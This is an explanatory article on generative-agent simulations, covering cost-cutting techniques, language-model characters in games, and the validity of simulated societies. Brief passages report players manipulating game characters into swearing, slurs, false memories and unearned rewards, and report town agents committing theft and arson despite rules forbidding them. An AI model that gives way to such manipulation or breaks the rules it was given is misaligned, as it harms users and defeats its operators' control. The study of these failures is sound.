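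Input accounts for about 97% of the tokens, so shortening the prompts saves more than shortening the answers. Providers also discount input they have recently processed, which for Luna reduces the price to a tenth. The discount matters most for coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every turn. Smallville's prompts are short and contain different memories each time, so there is less to reuse. On their own hardware, Xie and colleagues processed about 20% more work in the same time by reusing the shared beginnings of prompts.

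### Reusing plans and compressing relationships

Characters do many of the same things every day, and the original program calls the model to work out the details each time. Yu and colleagues' program stores those details for reuse. The model still writes a plan such as "Klaus is waking up and completing his morning routine", and the program compares the plan's embedding with those of earlier plans. If the cosine similarity to an earlier plan exceeds 0.97, and the objects that plan needs are present and in the right state, the program can reuse its steps, such as stretching, brushing teeth and leaving for the library. If no stored plan fits, the model breaks the new one into steps, which the program saves.

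Their second change shortens the prompts for conversations. In the original design, 30 to 45 retrieved memories take up about 2,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues summarise these in about 100 tokens and add a short label for the relationship, such as "acquaintances" or "friendly", which the model updates after each conversation. The label can also prevent mistakes like those in the original design, where Klaus sometimes took Isabella, the café owner, for a fellow student.

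In a town of three characters, plan reuse alone reduced token use to 40.2% of the original, and compression alone reduced it to 58.6%. Together they reduced it to 31.1%. With 25 characters, the combination reduced it to 42.7%, because the team left reactions and reflections unchanged and a busier town triggers more of both. Earlier runs had already built up a store of plans before these measurements, so a new town would save less at first. The largest saving came from a single character in a simulated home, who had nobody to talk to and used 3.4% of the original tokens.

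Yu and colleagues found no clear loss of believability. GPT-4 rated how human the activities and dialogue seemed on a five-point scale:

| | Original design | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Dialogue | 3.97 | 4.01 |

News also spread about as well as before. Over several runs, 4 to 12 characters heard about Sam's candidacy and 12 to 17 about Isabella's party, compared with 8 and 13 in the original 2023 study. But unlike in that study, no people ranked the versions, and GPT-4 may overlook repetition that would bother a viewer. When GPT-4 suspected that an AI had written the activities, the main reason was excessive minute-by-minute detail. Some of the calls that the original program uses for fine-grained planning may therefore make characters less believable.

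### Deciding less often

*Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of calls to the language model by having characters stick with an activity once it is chosen. The model picks a general activity, such as talking, and a goal for it. The character then continues until simple code ends the activity, for example when time runs out or the conversation becomes repetitive. During a conversation, the model still has to write each of the character's lines, but it doesn't have to decide each time whether the character should keep talking.

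A separate process keeps a running summary of recent events, emphasizing whatever is new or relevant to the character's goal. The character can act without waiting for the next update, so the program can update the summary less often and the character can reply faster to human players. When enough summaries have accumulated, the program groups similar ones, has the model condense each group, and deletes old memories that closely resemble new ones.

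Kaiya and colleagues put the cost of their design at $0.50 per character per hour of real time, compared with $25 for the Smallville design. The $25 is a rough estimate. They guessed that "thousands of dollars" meant a total bill of $2,000, then divided it by 25 characters, two days and 16 waking hours a day to get $2.50 per character per game hour. They multiplied this by ten, assuming that game time passes ten times as fast as real time. That assumption makes the difference between the two designs fifty-fold instead of fivefold.

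Their tests of the individual parts used a murder mystery with nine characters, in which the police officer identified the culprit more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes. Having characters choose a new activity at every step cost more and did not improve the result. It also made them fickle, shortening the average conversation from 70 seconds to 24. Removing the running summary or the condensed memory made the officer much less successful. These parts also use the model, so whether money can be saved without worsening the results depends on which calls are cut.

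The murder mystery tests whether characters can pass on and use information, which is only part of believability. The characters did worse in a scenario where a doctor had to diagnose a patient and a gardener had to realise that she grew the remedy. The doctor and the gardener both had some success in only two of seven runs. Kaiya and colleagues did not run the Smallville design on the same task, so the failures may be unrelated to the cost savings.

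### Letting distant characters run ahead

The original program processes characters one after another, and all of them must finish before the next ten-second step of game time begins. Processing them in parallel gives a limited speedup, because the other characters still have to wait for the few that are in conversation. With 25 characters, the model handled fewer than two calls at once on average.

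Most of this waiting is unnecessary. If Klaus is reading in the library, nothing Isabella does in the café during the next ten seconds can affect him. Xie and colleagues found that at each step a character depended on an average of only 1.85 characters, including itself. Their program, AI Metropolis, therefore lets characters be at different points in game time as long as they are far enough apart. Character A has to wait for character B if:

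distance ≤ (A's step − B's step + 1) × maximum speed + range of vision

In Smallville, characters can see four squares away and move at most one square per step. If Klaus and Isabella stay 30 squares apart, he can get up to 25 steps ahead of her, or about four minutes of game time, before he has to wait. Characters within five squares of each other at the same step advance together, because they might interact. When several calls are waiting, the program gives priority to the characters furthest behind, since they are the most likely to hold up others.

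This method simulated a full day with 25 characters on eight graphics processors 1.67 times as fast as ordinary parallel processing and 3.25 times as fast as processing one character at a time. In a busy hour with 500 characters, it was 4.15 times as fast as ordinary parallel processing. But Xie and colleagues reached 500 characters by joining copies of Smallville side by side and replaying recorded days. Characters in different copies never met, so they were easier to process separately.

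This method should not reduce believability, because characters still receive the same information and only the order of computation changes. It assumes that news travels no faster than a character can walk. If Isabella could telephone Klaus, she could affect him from any distance, and the program would need another rule. The method saves money for researchers who rent processors by the hour. It uses the same number of tokens, so researchers who pay a provider per token only get their results sooner.

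### One large model or several sizes

GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, so the choice of model can affect the cost more than any of these techniques. Franzen describes Luna as suited to narrow jobs, such as summarising, extracting information and answering simple questions. Many of Smallville's calls are narrow jobs too, such as picking emojis or updating the state of a coffee machine. If Luna handled 90% of the tokens and Astra the rest, the two-day run would cost about $93 instead of $853. Astra would still account for more than nine tenths of the bill, so it is worth limiting it to the steps that need it.

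The small model is a good candidate for importance ratings, since the study that compared newer models with people found that improving these ratings alone made little difference to behaviour. Using it for reflections is riskier because the program stores a mistaken conclusion and may use it for days. A daily outline also influences many later actions but needs only one call, so using a better model for it costs little.

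Kaiya and colleagues describe an earlier system, SwiftSage, that uses a small, specially trained model for short-term actions and GPT-4 for harder decisions. This reduced the number of tokens per action, but GPT-4's higher price still made SwiftSage 15 times as expensive as using GPT-3.5. A larger model may also use more tokens. In the three-character town, GPT-4 used about 12% more than GPT-3.5 because its plans and replies were longer.

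### Conversations in larger towns

The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the population. A town with *n* characters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

- 25 characters: 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs
- 1,000 characters: 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

The larger town has 40 times as many characters but 1,665 times as many pairs. If each pair has one ten-line conversation a day and each line needs 2,000 tokens of memories, those memories would cost $0.60 a day in the small town and about $1,000 in the large one at Luna's price. Compressing them to 100 tokens per line would reduce the large town's daily cost to about $50.

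No character has time for 999 conversations a day, so this is an upper limit. If the map grows with the population, each character may meet about as many others as before, and the total cost will rise roughly in proportion to the population. It rises faster if more characters crowd into the same places. Each conversation can also change a character's plans and add memories that lead to further reflection, so its cost includes more than generating the dialogue.

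The measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that token use per character depends more on who meets whom than on the number of characters. With the original design, the three-character town used about 758,000 tokens per character per day, while the 25-character town used 508,000. A likely reason is that the three characters were Isabella and two students who regularly had lunch at her café, so they met often.

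### What is lost when characters think less often

A character that reuses old decisions may not respond to changes in its circumstances. With stored plans, the model still writes Klaus's outline for the day, so bad news can lead him to skip the library. But if the outline says that he gets up and gets ready, he may follow the same steps as on any other morning, because the program checks whether the objects he needs are available but not whether he is upset. A character that commits to talking until a timer runs out may likewise ignore something that should interrupt the conversation.

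The original design also lacked some of this variety. When Yu and colleagues ran the three-character town repeatedly, the characters eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. Randomness in the model's output mostly changed how their activities were worded. A large enough store of plans could therefore cover nearly everything these characters would do in that town, which lowers the cost but makes them predictable.

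To counter this, the team added randomly chosen memories to the prompts, which they call "mind wandering". When Isabella's prompt included a memory that a toilet was idle, she decided to clean it before her party guests arrived. The characters' activities became more varied, and average token use rose by only about 4%, which is within the variation between runs. Each cost test covered two game days, which is too short for a viewer to tire of repeated routines, such as Klaus getting ready the same way every morning.

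## Generative agents as characters in games

The life simulation *inZOI* comes closest to the Smallville design among the best-known games that used language models in 2025 and 2026. It entered early access in March 2025 with an optional feature called Smart Zoi. When a player turns it on, a small language model picks each character's next action based on the character's current state and circumstances, and writes an accompanying thought. Before a character goes to sleep, the model writes a reflection on the day and uses it to plan the next, as a developer explains in Eneba's *Developer discusses the use of AI in life sim inZOI*. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the model, players can read the thoughts as they appear and type text that changes a character's actions or life goals.

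Players may not notice much difference. A promotional video shows a kind character buying food for a hungry man, but GamesRadar+'s *The Sims rival inZOI uses special Nvidia AI tech* points out that *The Sims* has had personalities and preferences from the start. A hand-written rule could have produced the same purchase, and the most visible novelty is the written thoughts.

### Characters that act and characters that mostly talk

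Other studios have built companions that follow spoken orders. In *Teammates*, a prototype shooter that Ubisoft (2025) tested with a few hundred players, the player talks to two armed squad members, Sofia and Pablo, and to a voice assistant called Jaspar. In an early scene the player has no weapon and must tell Sofia and Pablo where to take cover and whom to attack. Jaspar can highlight enemies, explain the story or pause the game. Krafton, which makes *inZOI*, announced a similar teammate for its shooter *PUBG* that can share loot, drive and fight, according to the announcement on TechPowerUp. These companions need to track the current battle more than they need to remember last week's events, so they can do without much of Smallville's memory design.

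In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who used a language model mainly to talk. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' voice software let him answer players in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, according to CGMagazine's *State of Unreal 2025*. In the martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet*, some minor characters reply to whatever the player types or says. A player who befriends one of them by chatting receives weekly gifts, according to *Where Winds Meet* from Deltia's Gaming.

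Since 30 July 2026, outside developers have been able to publish *Fortnite* games, called islands, with talking characters of their own. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes characters that remember what has happened in the session and can trigger events. (NPCs are non-player characters, the ones that no player controls.)

Research prototypes vary in the same way. Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on such characters and found 15 systems that only talk, 15 that talk and act, and 10 that act but talk little. Only 13 of the 42 had long-term memory. The characters routinely contradicted themselves within a session, and no system kept them consistent over many sessions.

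### Response time and cost per player

Characters in a game need to respond faster than those in Smallville, which a researcher can leave running for days, because the player is waiting for an answer. In the studies that Mian and colleagues reviewed, characters using GPT-4 or GPT-4o took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, whereas games usually aim for less than one second. In a mystery game with 15-second replies, 40% of players named the delay as a problem. Those models are now two to three years old, but speed was still a concern in April 2026, when Epic Games wrote that responses were slower than it expected them to be in the final release.

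The cost also continues for as long as people play. Mian and colleagues give the example of a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters, or 50 million model calls a day. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, and with calls as short as Smallville's, this would cost about $3,800 a day, or 11 cents per player per month. Adding 2,000 tokens of memories to every prompt would cost another $10,000 a day, and generated voices would cost extra. Epic Games says in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) that it may limit how much islands can use the feature.

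*inZOI* avoids these fees by running its model on the player's graphics card. The model has only 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it still takes computing power from the game. On a high-end card, turning on Smart Zoi cut the frame rate from 120 to 45 images per second, according to KrASIA's *inZOI is what happens when The Sims meets AI*. Players can reduce the load by limiting the feature to characters on the screen.

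Small models can also make characters less convincing. KrASIA describes an *inZOI* character who flew into a rage after stepping in a puddle, and attributes much of this unpredictability to the model. The developers of *Killer on Board*, a research game, found that even a model with 3 billion parameters could not give the game's characters distinct personalities. None of the papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed measured how much quality a game loses for each second it saves.

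### Staying in the fiction and protecting the plot

A player of *Where Winds Meet* asked a character what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. The character suggested deep-frying the potatoes but noted that people in China did not know tomatoes "back then", according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. The game is set in the Song dynasty, so the character was describing his own time as the past. Potatoes had not reached China either. The model correctly ruled out ketchup but did not consistently speak as someone living in that period.

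Players also test these characters on purpose. Some convinced the same character of events that had never happened, a weakness that Park and colleagues called memory hacking. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reports that others talked quest-givers into handing over rewards for tasks they had not done. In *Fortnite*, players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs, and Epic released a fix within days.

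According to GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?*, the chat characters in *Where Winds Meet* do not replace its major characters or affect its lore. This simple limit protects the main plot from such tricks, but it also means that even a serious conversation can change little in the wider world. In Smallville, by contrast, a user could change the mayoral race by persuading John Lin to run.

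### Scripted rules around generated speech

Designers can let a conversation affect the game without leaving every decision to the model. Epic gives the example of a player who must reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy of entering a tournament. The model returns its verdict as a structured output, a value in a fixed format that ordinary code can read, and the code then opens the city gates. If the code also checks the player's level, a player below the required level can't get in just by convincing the character.

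The rules can also make persuasion gradual. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for a student whom the player has to befriend. The student's favourability towards the player starts at 20, and at 100 the student agrees to become the player's partner on later projects. At each turn, the model returns a reply and a whole number for the change in favourability. The prompt suggests a range of −5 to 15, so even a player who earns 15 points every time needs six turns. The range is only an instruction to the model, but a programmer could have the code reject any number outside it.

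*Killer on Board* uses a behaviour tree to switch between states and a language model for dialogue. Another system in the review by Mian and colleagues, BPST, uses a language model only before release, to write each line in several emotional tones. A simpler algorithm chooses among them during play. Designers can check every line in advance and players wait less than a second for a reply, but the character cannot give a new answer to an unexpected question.

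Many designers rely mainly on instructions in the prompt. One team found that short personality descriptions could not cover every situation and that GPT filled the gaps with unintended violence. Only two of the 42 systems had a separate safety filter or similar guardrail.

### Whether the characters improve play

Hsu and colleagues compared the two kinds of character directly. They randomly assigned 130 players, mostly students, to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival. Half typed freely to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini, while the other half chose from prepared options and received scripted replies. Both groups completed the same seven tasks, such as casual chat, finding a lost key and negotiating a budget, and then rated the game.

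| Average rating | Scripted characters | Language-model characters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |
| Sense of autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in overall experience. Players felt freer with the language model, but they found the game harder to use, trusted it less, and needed more mental effort for every task. The gap in effort was smallest for finding the key (5.57 against 5.20) and largest for designing a promotional image (5.14 against 3.04), though both groups rated the experience of designing the image at 5.13.

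Typing takes more effort than choosing an option, so the language model does not explain the whole difference. A third version with prepared options and generated replies would have separated the effect of typing from the effect of the model. The experiment also tested conversation in a single short game, so it cannot show whether players would value characters that remember them for weeks.

A smaller experiment suggests that a capable companion can make a game less fun. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a virtual-reality puzzle that 24 people played in four modes, ranging from no help to an AI that played by itself. When the AI played by itself, the game required the least effort, but players felt less challenge, autonomy, immersion and enjoyment. A squad member in a game like *Teammates* could have the same effect if it won fights without waiting for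 orders.

In the mystery game with the slow replies, 28 players' conversations with the characters led to events beyond the game's written story. The researchers identified these events by having GPT-4 turn the dialogue logs into graphs. Players evidently used their freedom, but the new events don't show whether they enjoyed it. Evidence from other studies is hard to combine because 16 of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed had no comparison condition, and those that tested players typically had only 25 to 30 participants.

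### Attachment, persuasion and over-reliance

Park and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might become emotionally attached to generative agents even if they knew the agents were programs. They proposed that agents should disclose that they are programs, and that developers should prevent inappropriate behaviour such as returning a declaration of love.

Disclosing that a character is an AI is awkward in a game because it breaks the fiction. The prompt that Hsu and colleagues published tells the model to stay in character at all times and never mention AI, so the disclosure would have to appear elsewhere in the game, for instance on a start screen. Epic Games has adopted something close to the second safeguard. Its rules forbid developers to create romantic partners or characters that give medical or mental health advice. According to its *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*,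 parents can also control whether their children talk to these characters, and a player who mentions self-harm gets a reply recommending professional help.

There is little evidence yet on how attached players become. Ubisoft's developers say that players in early experiments connected quickly with the characters. But in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, players felt almost the same social presence (the sense of being with someone) with language-model characters (5.48) as with scripted ones (5.40). That result comes from one session, and attachment may take longer to develop. The weekly gifts in *Where Winds Meet* give players a practical reason to keep making friends.

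Park and colleagues also worried about deepfakes, misinformation and personalized persuasion. They recommended that platforms log everything users and agents write, so that someone could detect misuse and intervene. Epic Games keeps a transcript only if a player reports a character. This protects players' privacy, but players who don't notice they are being manipulated won't report it. In the well-known incidents in *Fortnite*, where Darth Vader swore, and *Where Winds Meet*, players manipulated characters. We can learn little from these incidents about characters manipulating players, because successful persuasion is much harder to notice than swearing.

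The team spent about a year building its agents and had hoped that the effort required would deter some people from misusing such agents. Much less effort is needed now that a *Fortnite* developer can create a talking character by writing a prompt and choosing a voice.

The researchers worried more about errors outside games. A household system that misjudged its user's goals could cause annoyance or harm, so they advised designers of such systems to follow established guidelines for human-AI interaction.

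Their last concern was that designers would replace real people with simulated users. They recommended using agents for early prototypes or for tests too risky for human participants, but never as a substitute for human input. Experience with released games supports this advice. Players found the loophole for quest rewards soon after *Where Winds Meet* came out, and simulated players might well have missed it, especially if their model made them as polite as Smallville's inhabitants.

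### Objections from actors and writers

On 19 May 2025, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs voice actors for *Fortnite*. In its statement, the union accused the company of replacing human performers without notifying it or bargaining over terms, and mentioned the actors who had previously imitated Darth Vader's voice in games. The union accepts that performers and their estates may license digital copies of a voice, and *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, describes the dispute as one about process, not the technology itself. Union members had been on strike over AI in video games since July 2024, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*.

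Epic said that Jones's family had authorised the use of his voice, according to 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026). The family's consent does not resolve the complaint about the other actors. For the 36 *Fortnite* characters that received generated voices in July 2026, Epic recorded independent professional actors who had agreed to let it develop voice models from their performances. It also said it would work with the relevant guilds and the characters' earlier actors to make the original voices available. 3DM notes that it is unclear whether the newly recorded actors belong to a union.

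Writers and designers have raised a different objection, about quality. hey.paris' *Constraints are the point* argues that the best game dialogue gives players only what they need at the right moment, and that a character with an answer for everything is boring. Virginie Mosser, the narrative director of *Teammates*, says she first shared the common concerns about AI but found that the work still needed her. She writes the story and the personalities, then sets what she calls "fences" within which the characters can improvise. A colleague of hers on Ubisoft's earlier prototype, Neo NPC, said that an expressive character still needs an expressive actor, as quoted by TechPowerUp. Both were promoting their own projects, and neither statement shows how many writers or actors a finished game would employ.

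The players in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues saw a use for both kinds of dialogue. Those who talked to scripted characters most often chose investigation and negotiation as the tasks best suited to prepared options, and many said the options made the reasoning clearer or reduced mental effort. Those who talked to language-model characters thought free conversation worked best for casual chat and building relationships. *Where Winds Meet* divides its dialogue in much the same way, with a scripted main story and improvised talk for minor characters.

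## Larger simulated societies and whether they resemble real ones

Many researchers who simulate societies want to learn how groups of people behave, whereas a game's characters only have to entertain the player. Since 2023, these researchers have built simulations with far more agents than Smallville's 25, and others that run for weeks. The results are harder to judge because nobody can follow a thousand agents the way an evaluator followed one character in Smallville.

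### Project Sid's villages in *Minecraft*

In 2024 the company Altera published Project Sid, a series of simulations in the building game *Minecraft*. One of them had 1,000 agents, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025). Unlike Smallville's characters, Altera's agents have separate modules that run in parallel, so an agent can keep talking while it digs. A central controller keeps its words and actions consistent.

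*AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes the smaller experiment on specialised roles. In each 20-minute run, thirty agents shared a village and the task of surviving and building it up together. Nobody assigned them jobs. The researchers identified 15 roles from the agents' goals and actions, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. When they removed the part of the program that works out what other agents are trying to do, the agents' work became more alike and less stable, and an agent that had planned to farm might soon switch to mining.

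The comparison suggests that stable roles depended on the agents taking account of one another, but it is weaker evidence of why people specialise. Scouts and strategists appeared when the researchers gave the village a military goal, and curators and collectors appeared when they gave it an artistic one. A language model can connect "military" with "scout" from its training data alone, whereas a person has to spend years learning a trade.

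Altera also examined whether agents would follow and change collective rules, and tracked how cultural memes and a religion spread among them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, criticise the company for watching the simulation and simply asserting that it matched human behaviour.

### AgentSociety and OASIS

AgentSociety (2025) simulates the residents of a city. Its developers used it to study political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, places it among simulators used to test policies on tens of thousands of agents.

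OASIS (2024) simulates social media platforms with up to a million agents. One of its tests examines an effect also seen among people on Reddit, where an early like or dislike on a comment influences how later readers vote. The agents also followed the first vote, but Larooij and Törnberg note that they did so more strongly than people. A platform that used OASIS to estimate how much a few fake likes could influence votes on a comment would therefore probably overestimate the effect.

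Simulating more agents, even a million, does not correct an error they all share, such as being too ready to follow the others.

### Emergence AI's five towns

The company Emergence AI kept its populations small and varied the language model instead. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) set up five towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days, compared with the four hours of real time they report for Project Sid. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, kept diaries, and could use more than 120 tools, some only in certain places. For instance, an agent had to go to the town hall to vote on a proposal.

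The instructions prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the program did not prevent them. Each agent lost energy over time and died if it ran out. According to 虎嗅网, agents bought energy with credits. Every two days the agents voted on who had contributed most, and the top three received credits.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and report the same general outcome each time, although the numbers varied. The published figures come from one representative run per town. In the table below, the crime counts for the Claude, Grok and GPT towns come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and those for the other two towns come from 虎嗅网.

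| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they failed to do what was necessary to survive, which looks more like losing a game than like the collapse of a society. The experiment also cannot separate differences between companies from differences in capability, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-sized model and the other three are their companies' smaller, cheaper versions.

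Agents in the peaceful Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues describe this as stable, deliberative government, but on their own scale, anything above 85% counts as rubber-stamping. Smallville's characters were similarly reluctant to disagree.

In the mixed town, agents running on Claude did commit crimes. One stole twice from an arsonist who had burned its home. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it. That is plausible, though the agents in the Claude-only town had no arsonist to provoke them, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to one.

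The mixed town's survivors also approved a proposal to add a new resident called Lux. The proposal was listed as implemented in the town hall's records, but no such agent appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux and published a welcome letter.

Akkil and colleagues want to know how AI agents behave when they run together for a long time. Such episodes are useful findings for that purpose, but they don't show how ten people would behave in the same town. The results depended so much on the model that anyone using such a town to represent people would first have to justify their choice of model.

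### How researchers had checked their simulations

Social scientists were simulating societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows a few programmed rules, and the researcher observes what happens when many of them interact. Thomas Schelling used this method in the early 1970s to show how segregated neighbourhoods can arise from people's preferences about their neighbours. Critics objected that the rules oversimplified people and often reflected the modeller's assumptions instead of data.

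Language models seem to answer the first objection, since generative agents can argue, remember and change their minds. To see whether researchers had dealt with the second, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulations with interacting agents, including those on Smallville, Project Sid and OASIS. In 22 of the papers, the main evidence was subjective, such as a judgement that the behaviour looked believable or resembled a familiar social pattern, and 15 of these had no other kind of evidence. The judges included the researchers themselves, crowdworkers and other language models.

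Even papers that used real data often compared the wrong thing. Several social media simulations were meant to study how an algorithm affects users, but they were tested on whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Who responds to whom, and when, matters more for studying an algorithm's effects, because a simulation could get the style of every post right and still be wrong about which ones spread.

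Most of the studies relied on a single run. None systematically tested how much its results depended on its settings, and in their review Larooij and Törnberg attribute this lack of testing to the cost of running so many agents. Validity, meaning how far a simulation's results hold for the people it represents, was therefore largely an open question in early 2025, when they searched for studies.

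### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), a larger audit, looks for design flaws in 576 such simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. The last column of the table shows the ten studies of open-ended societies, the category closest to Smallville. The percentages exclude studies that did not report enough to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Open-ended societies |
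|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to ready-made statistics | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents retain and update what they learn | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot tell what the study is testing | 37.7% | 87.5% |
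| Realism | The comparison uses data on real people | 36.1% | 0% |

Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The open-ended societies did well on unawareness, presumably because a day in a town does not resemble any particular experiment. But none of them used data about real communities as a reference.

To test whether the models were unaware of each study's purpose, the auditors gave six recent language models the study's instructions and asked what the study was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. Participants who guess the hypothesis may act to confirm it, which psychologists have long worried about with people. In an earlier pilot, older models answered correctly in 50.8% of cases, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the increase may not be entirely due to better models.

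The same six models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents excessively. This figure is probably less reliable, because the models' ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings on a sample, partly because the models flagged personality descriptions that the humans considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

The auditors then reran five published experiments with the flaws removed. In one, agents decided whether to believe fake news. The original prompt told them that people often show confirmation bias and that they should too. When the auditors removed that sentence, the share who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a version of the telephone game, the original prompt told agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without this instruction, the message changed faster as it went down the chain.

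A third experiment concerned social balance, the theory that groups of three tend towards arrangements in which, for example, the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The original agents received a list of who liked whom, and some mentioned the theory in their reasoning. In the rerun, the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Letting the agents interact made almost no difference. Also giving them varied profiles brought the drop to 14 percentage points, and hiding the theory as well brought it to 26.

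Agents also followed the majority less often when they heard opinions in a discussion than when they read how many others had chosen each answer. The fifth result, that a few agents in a growing social network collect a large share of the connections, held even when newcomers chose friends by talking to other agents and could not see how popular those agents were.

These reruns do not show what share of all published results would disappear, because the auditors chose studies that had released their code, broke at least one of two principles and claimed to resemble human behaviour. Some corrections may also make an experiment less realistic. People on the internet see how many others liked something, so an experiment that shows agents the count may be closer to life than a round-table discussion. Someone would have to run the fake news experiment with people to find out whether 56.1% or 32.8%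 is closer to human behaviour.

### Comparing agents with groups of people

Bin Tareaf compared agents' behavior with published human results in five kinds of economic and social game, using 12 language models and 9,115 runs. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor loses 0.6. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round.

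Eight of the 11 models with enough data gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same amount throughout, and one gave less. A simple program that gives more when others give more came closer to human behavior, with its giving falling from 48% to 7%.

Trivial changes in format could have large effects. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, listing the two options in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most such changes made no significant difference, but a researcher cannot tell beforehand which ones will matter.

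All 12 models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models might do better. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested eight more recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 classic experiments. Each experiment changes one factor, such as the penalty for not contributing, and measures the effect on a group. The models first had to predict the direction of the effect from a description. Then they played the participants. The score for both tasks is:

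net score = share of results in the right direction − share in the wrong direction

The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the right direction in 92.0% of cases and the wrong one in 7.3%, for a net score of 0.847. When it played the participants, the effect went the right way in 66.0% of cases and the wrong way in 20.7%, for a net score of 0.453. All eight models were better at predicting than at simulating. They did worst on experiments about networks and communication, where the average simulation score was 0.011. The spread of news through a town or a social media platform belongs in this category.

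Performance tended to be worse when more steps separated the change from its effect, which fits the researchers' explanation that small errors accumulate. Even if agents choose each action as often as people do, they may respond differently to what others have just done, which changes the situation for the next response.

This seems to conflict with the auditors' worry that models recognise an experiment and act out the textbook result. When Zheng, Yao and their team showed GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation, its score rose only to 0.520, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The two findings may apply to different kinds of experiment. An agent who sees a list of friends and enemies can make the textbook choice in one step. A group of agents has a much harder time producing a textbook result over several rounds, because each agent sees only part of what is going on.

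### Why many agents may count as one observation

Agents in the same simulation run read each other's posts and share a history, so an accident early in the run can affect many of them. Running OASIS once with a million agents therefore provides a smaller sample than the number of agents suggests. In this respect it is like studying one country, which has a single history however large its population.

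Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects copies of one model. They put eight copies into each run and gave them private briefings on how to divide a budget. In some runs the copies held 30 rounds of conversations, and in others they did not talk. All the copies answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. The answers changed more among the copies that had talked, although the questions had nothing to do with budgets.

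Talking to others was not the only cause. Copies that spent the same amount of effort writing alone also changed, and the remaining difference between them and the copies that had talked could have been due to chance. A change in the answers also does not prove that the copies influenced one another, since each could have changed independently. The more direct measure is the correlation *ρ* between agents in the same run. The usual formula for the number of independent observations that *n* correlated agents are worth is:

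effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The estimates of *ρ* ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129. At the highest estimate, eight agents provide about as much information as 4.2 independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*ρ*, so even with a correlation of just 0.01, a million agents would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. This is a rough illustration, because agents at opposite ends of a large network may hardly affect each other. But it shows why the researchers treat each run as a single observation and question margins of error calculated from the posts within one run, such as those in OASIS. Ten runs with 1,000 agents each may be more informative than one run with 10,000.

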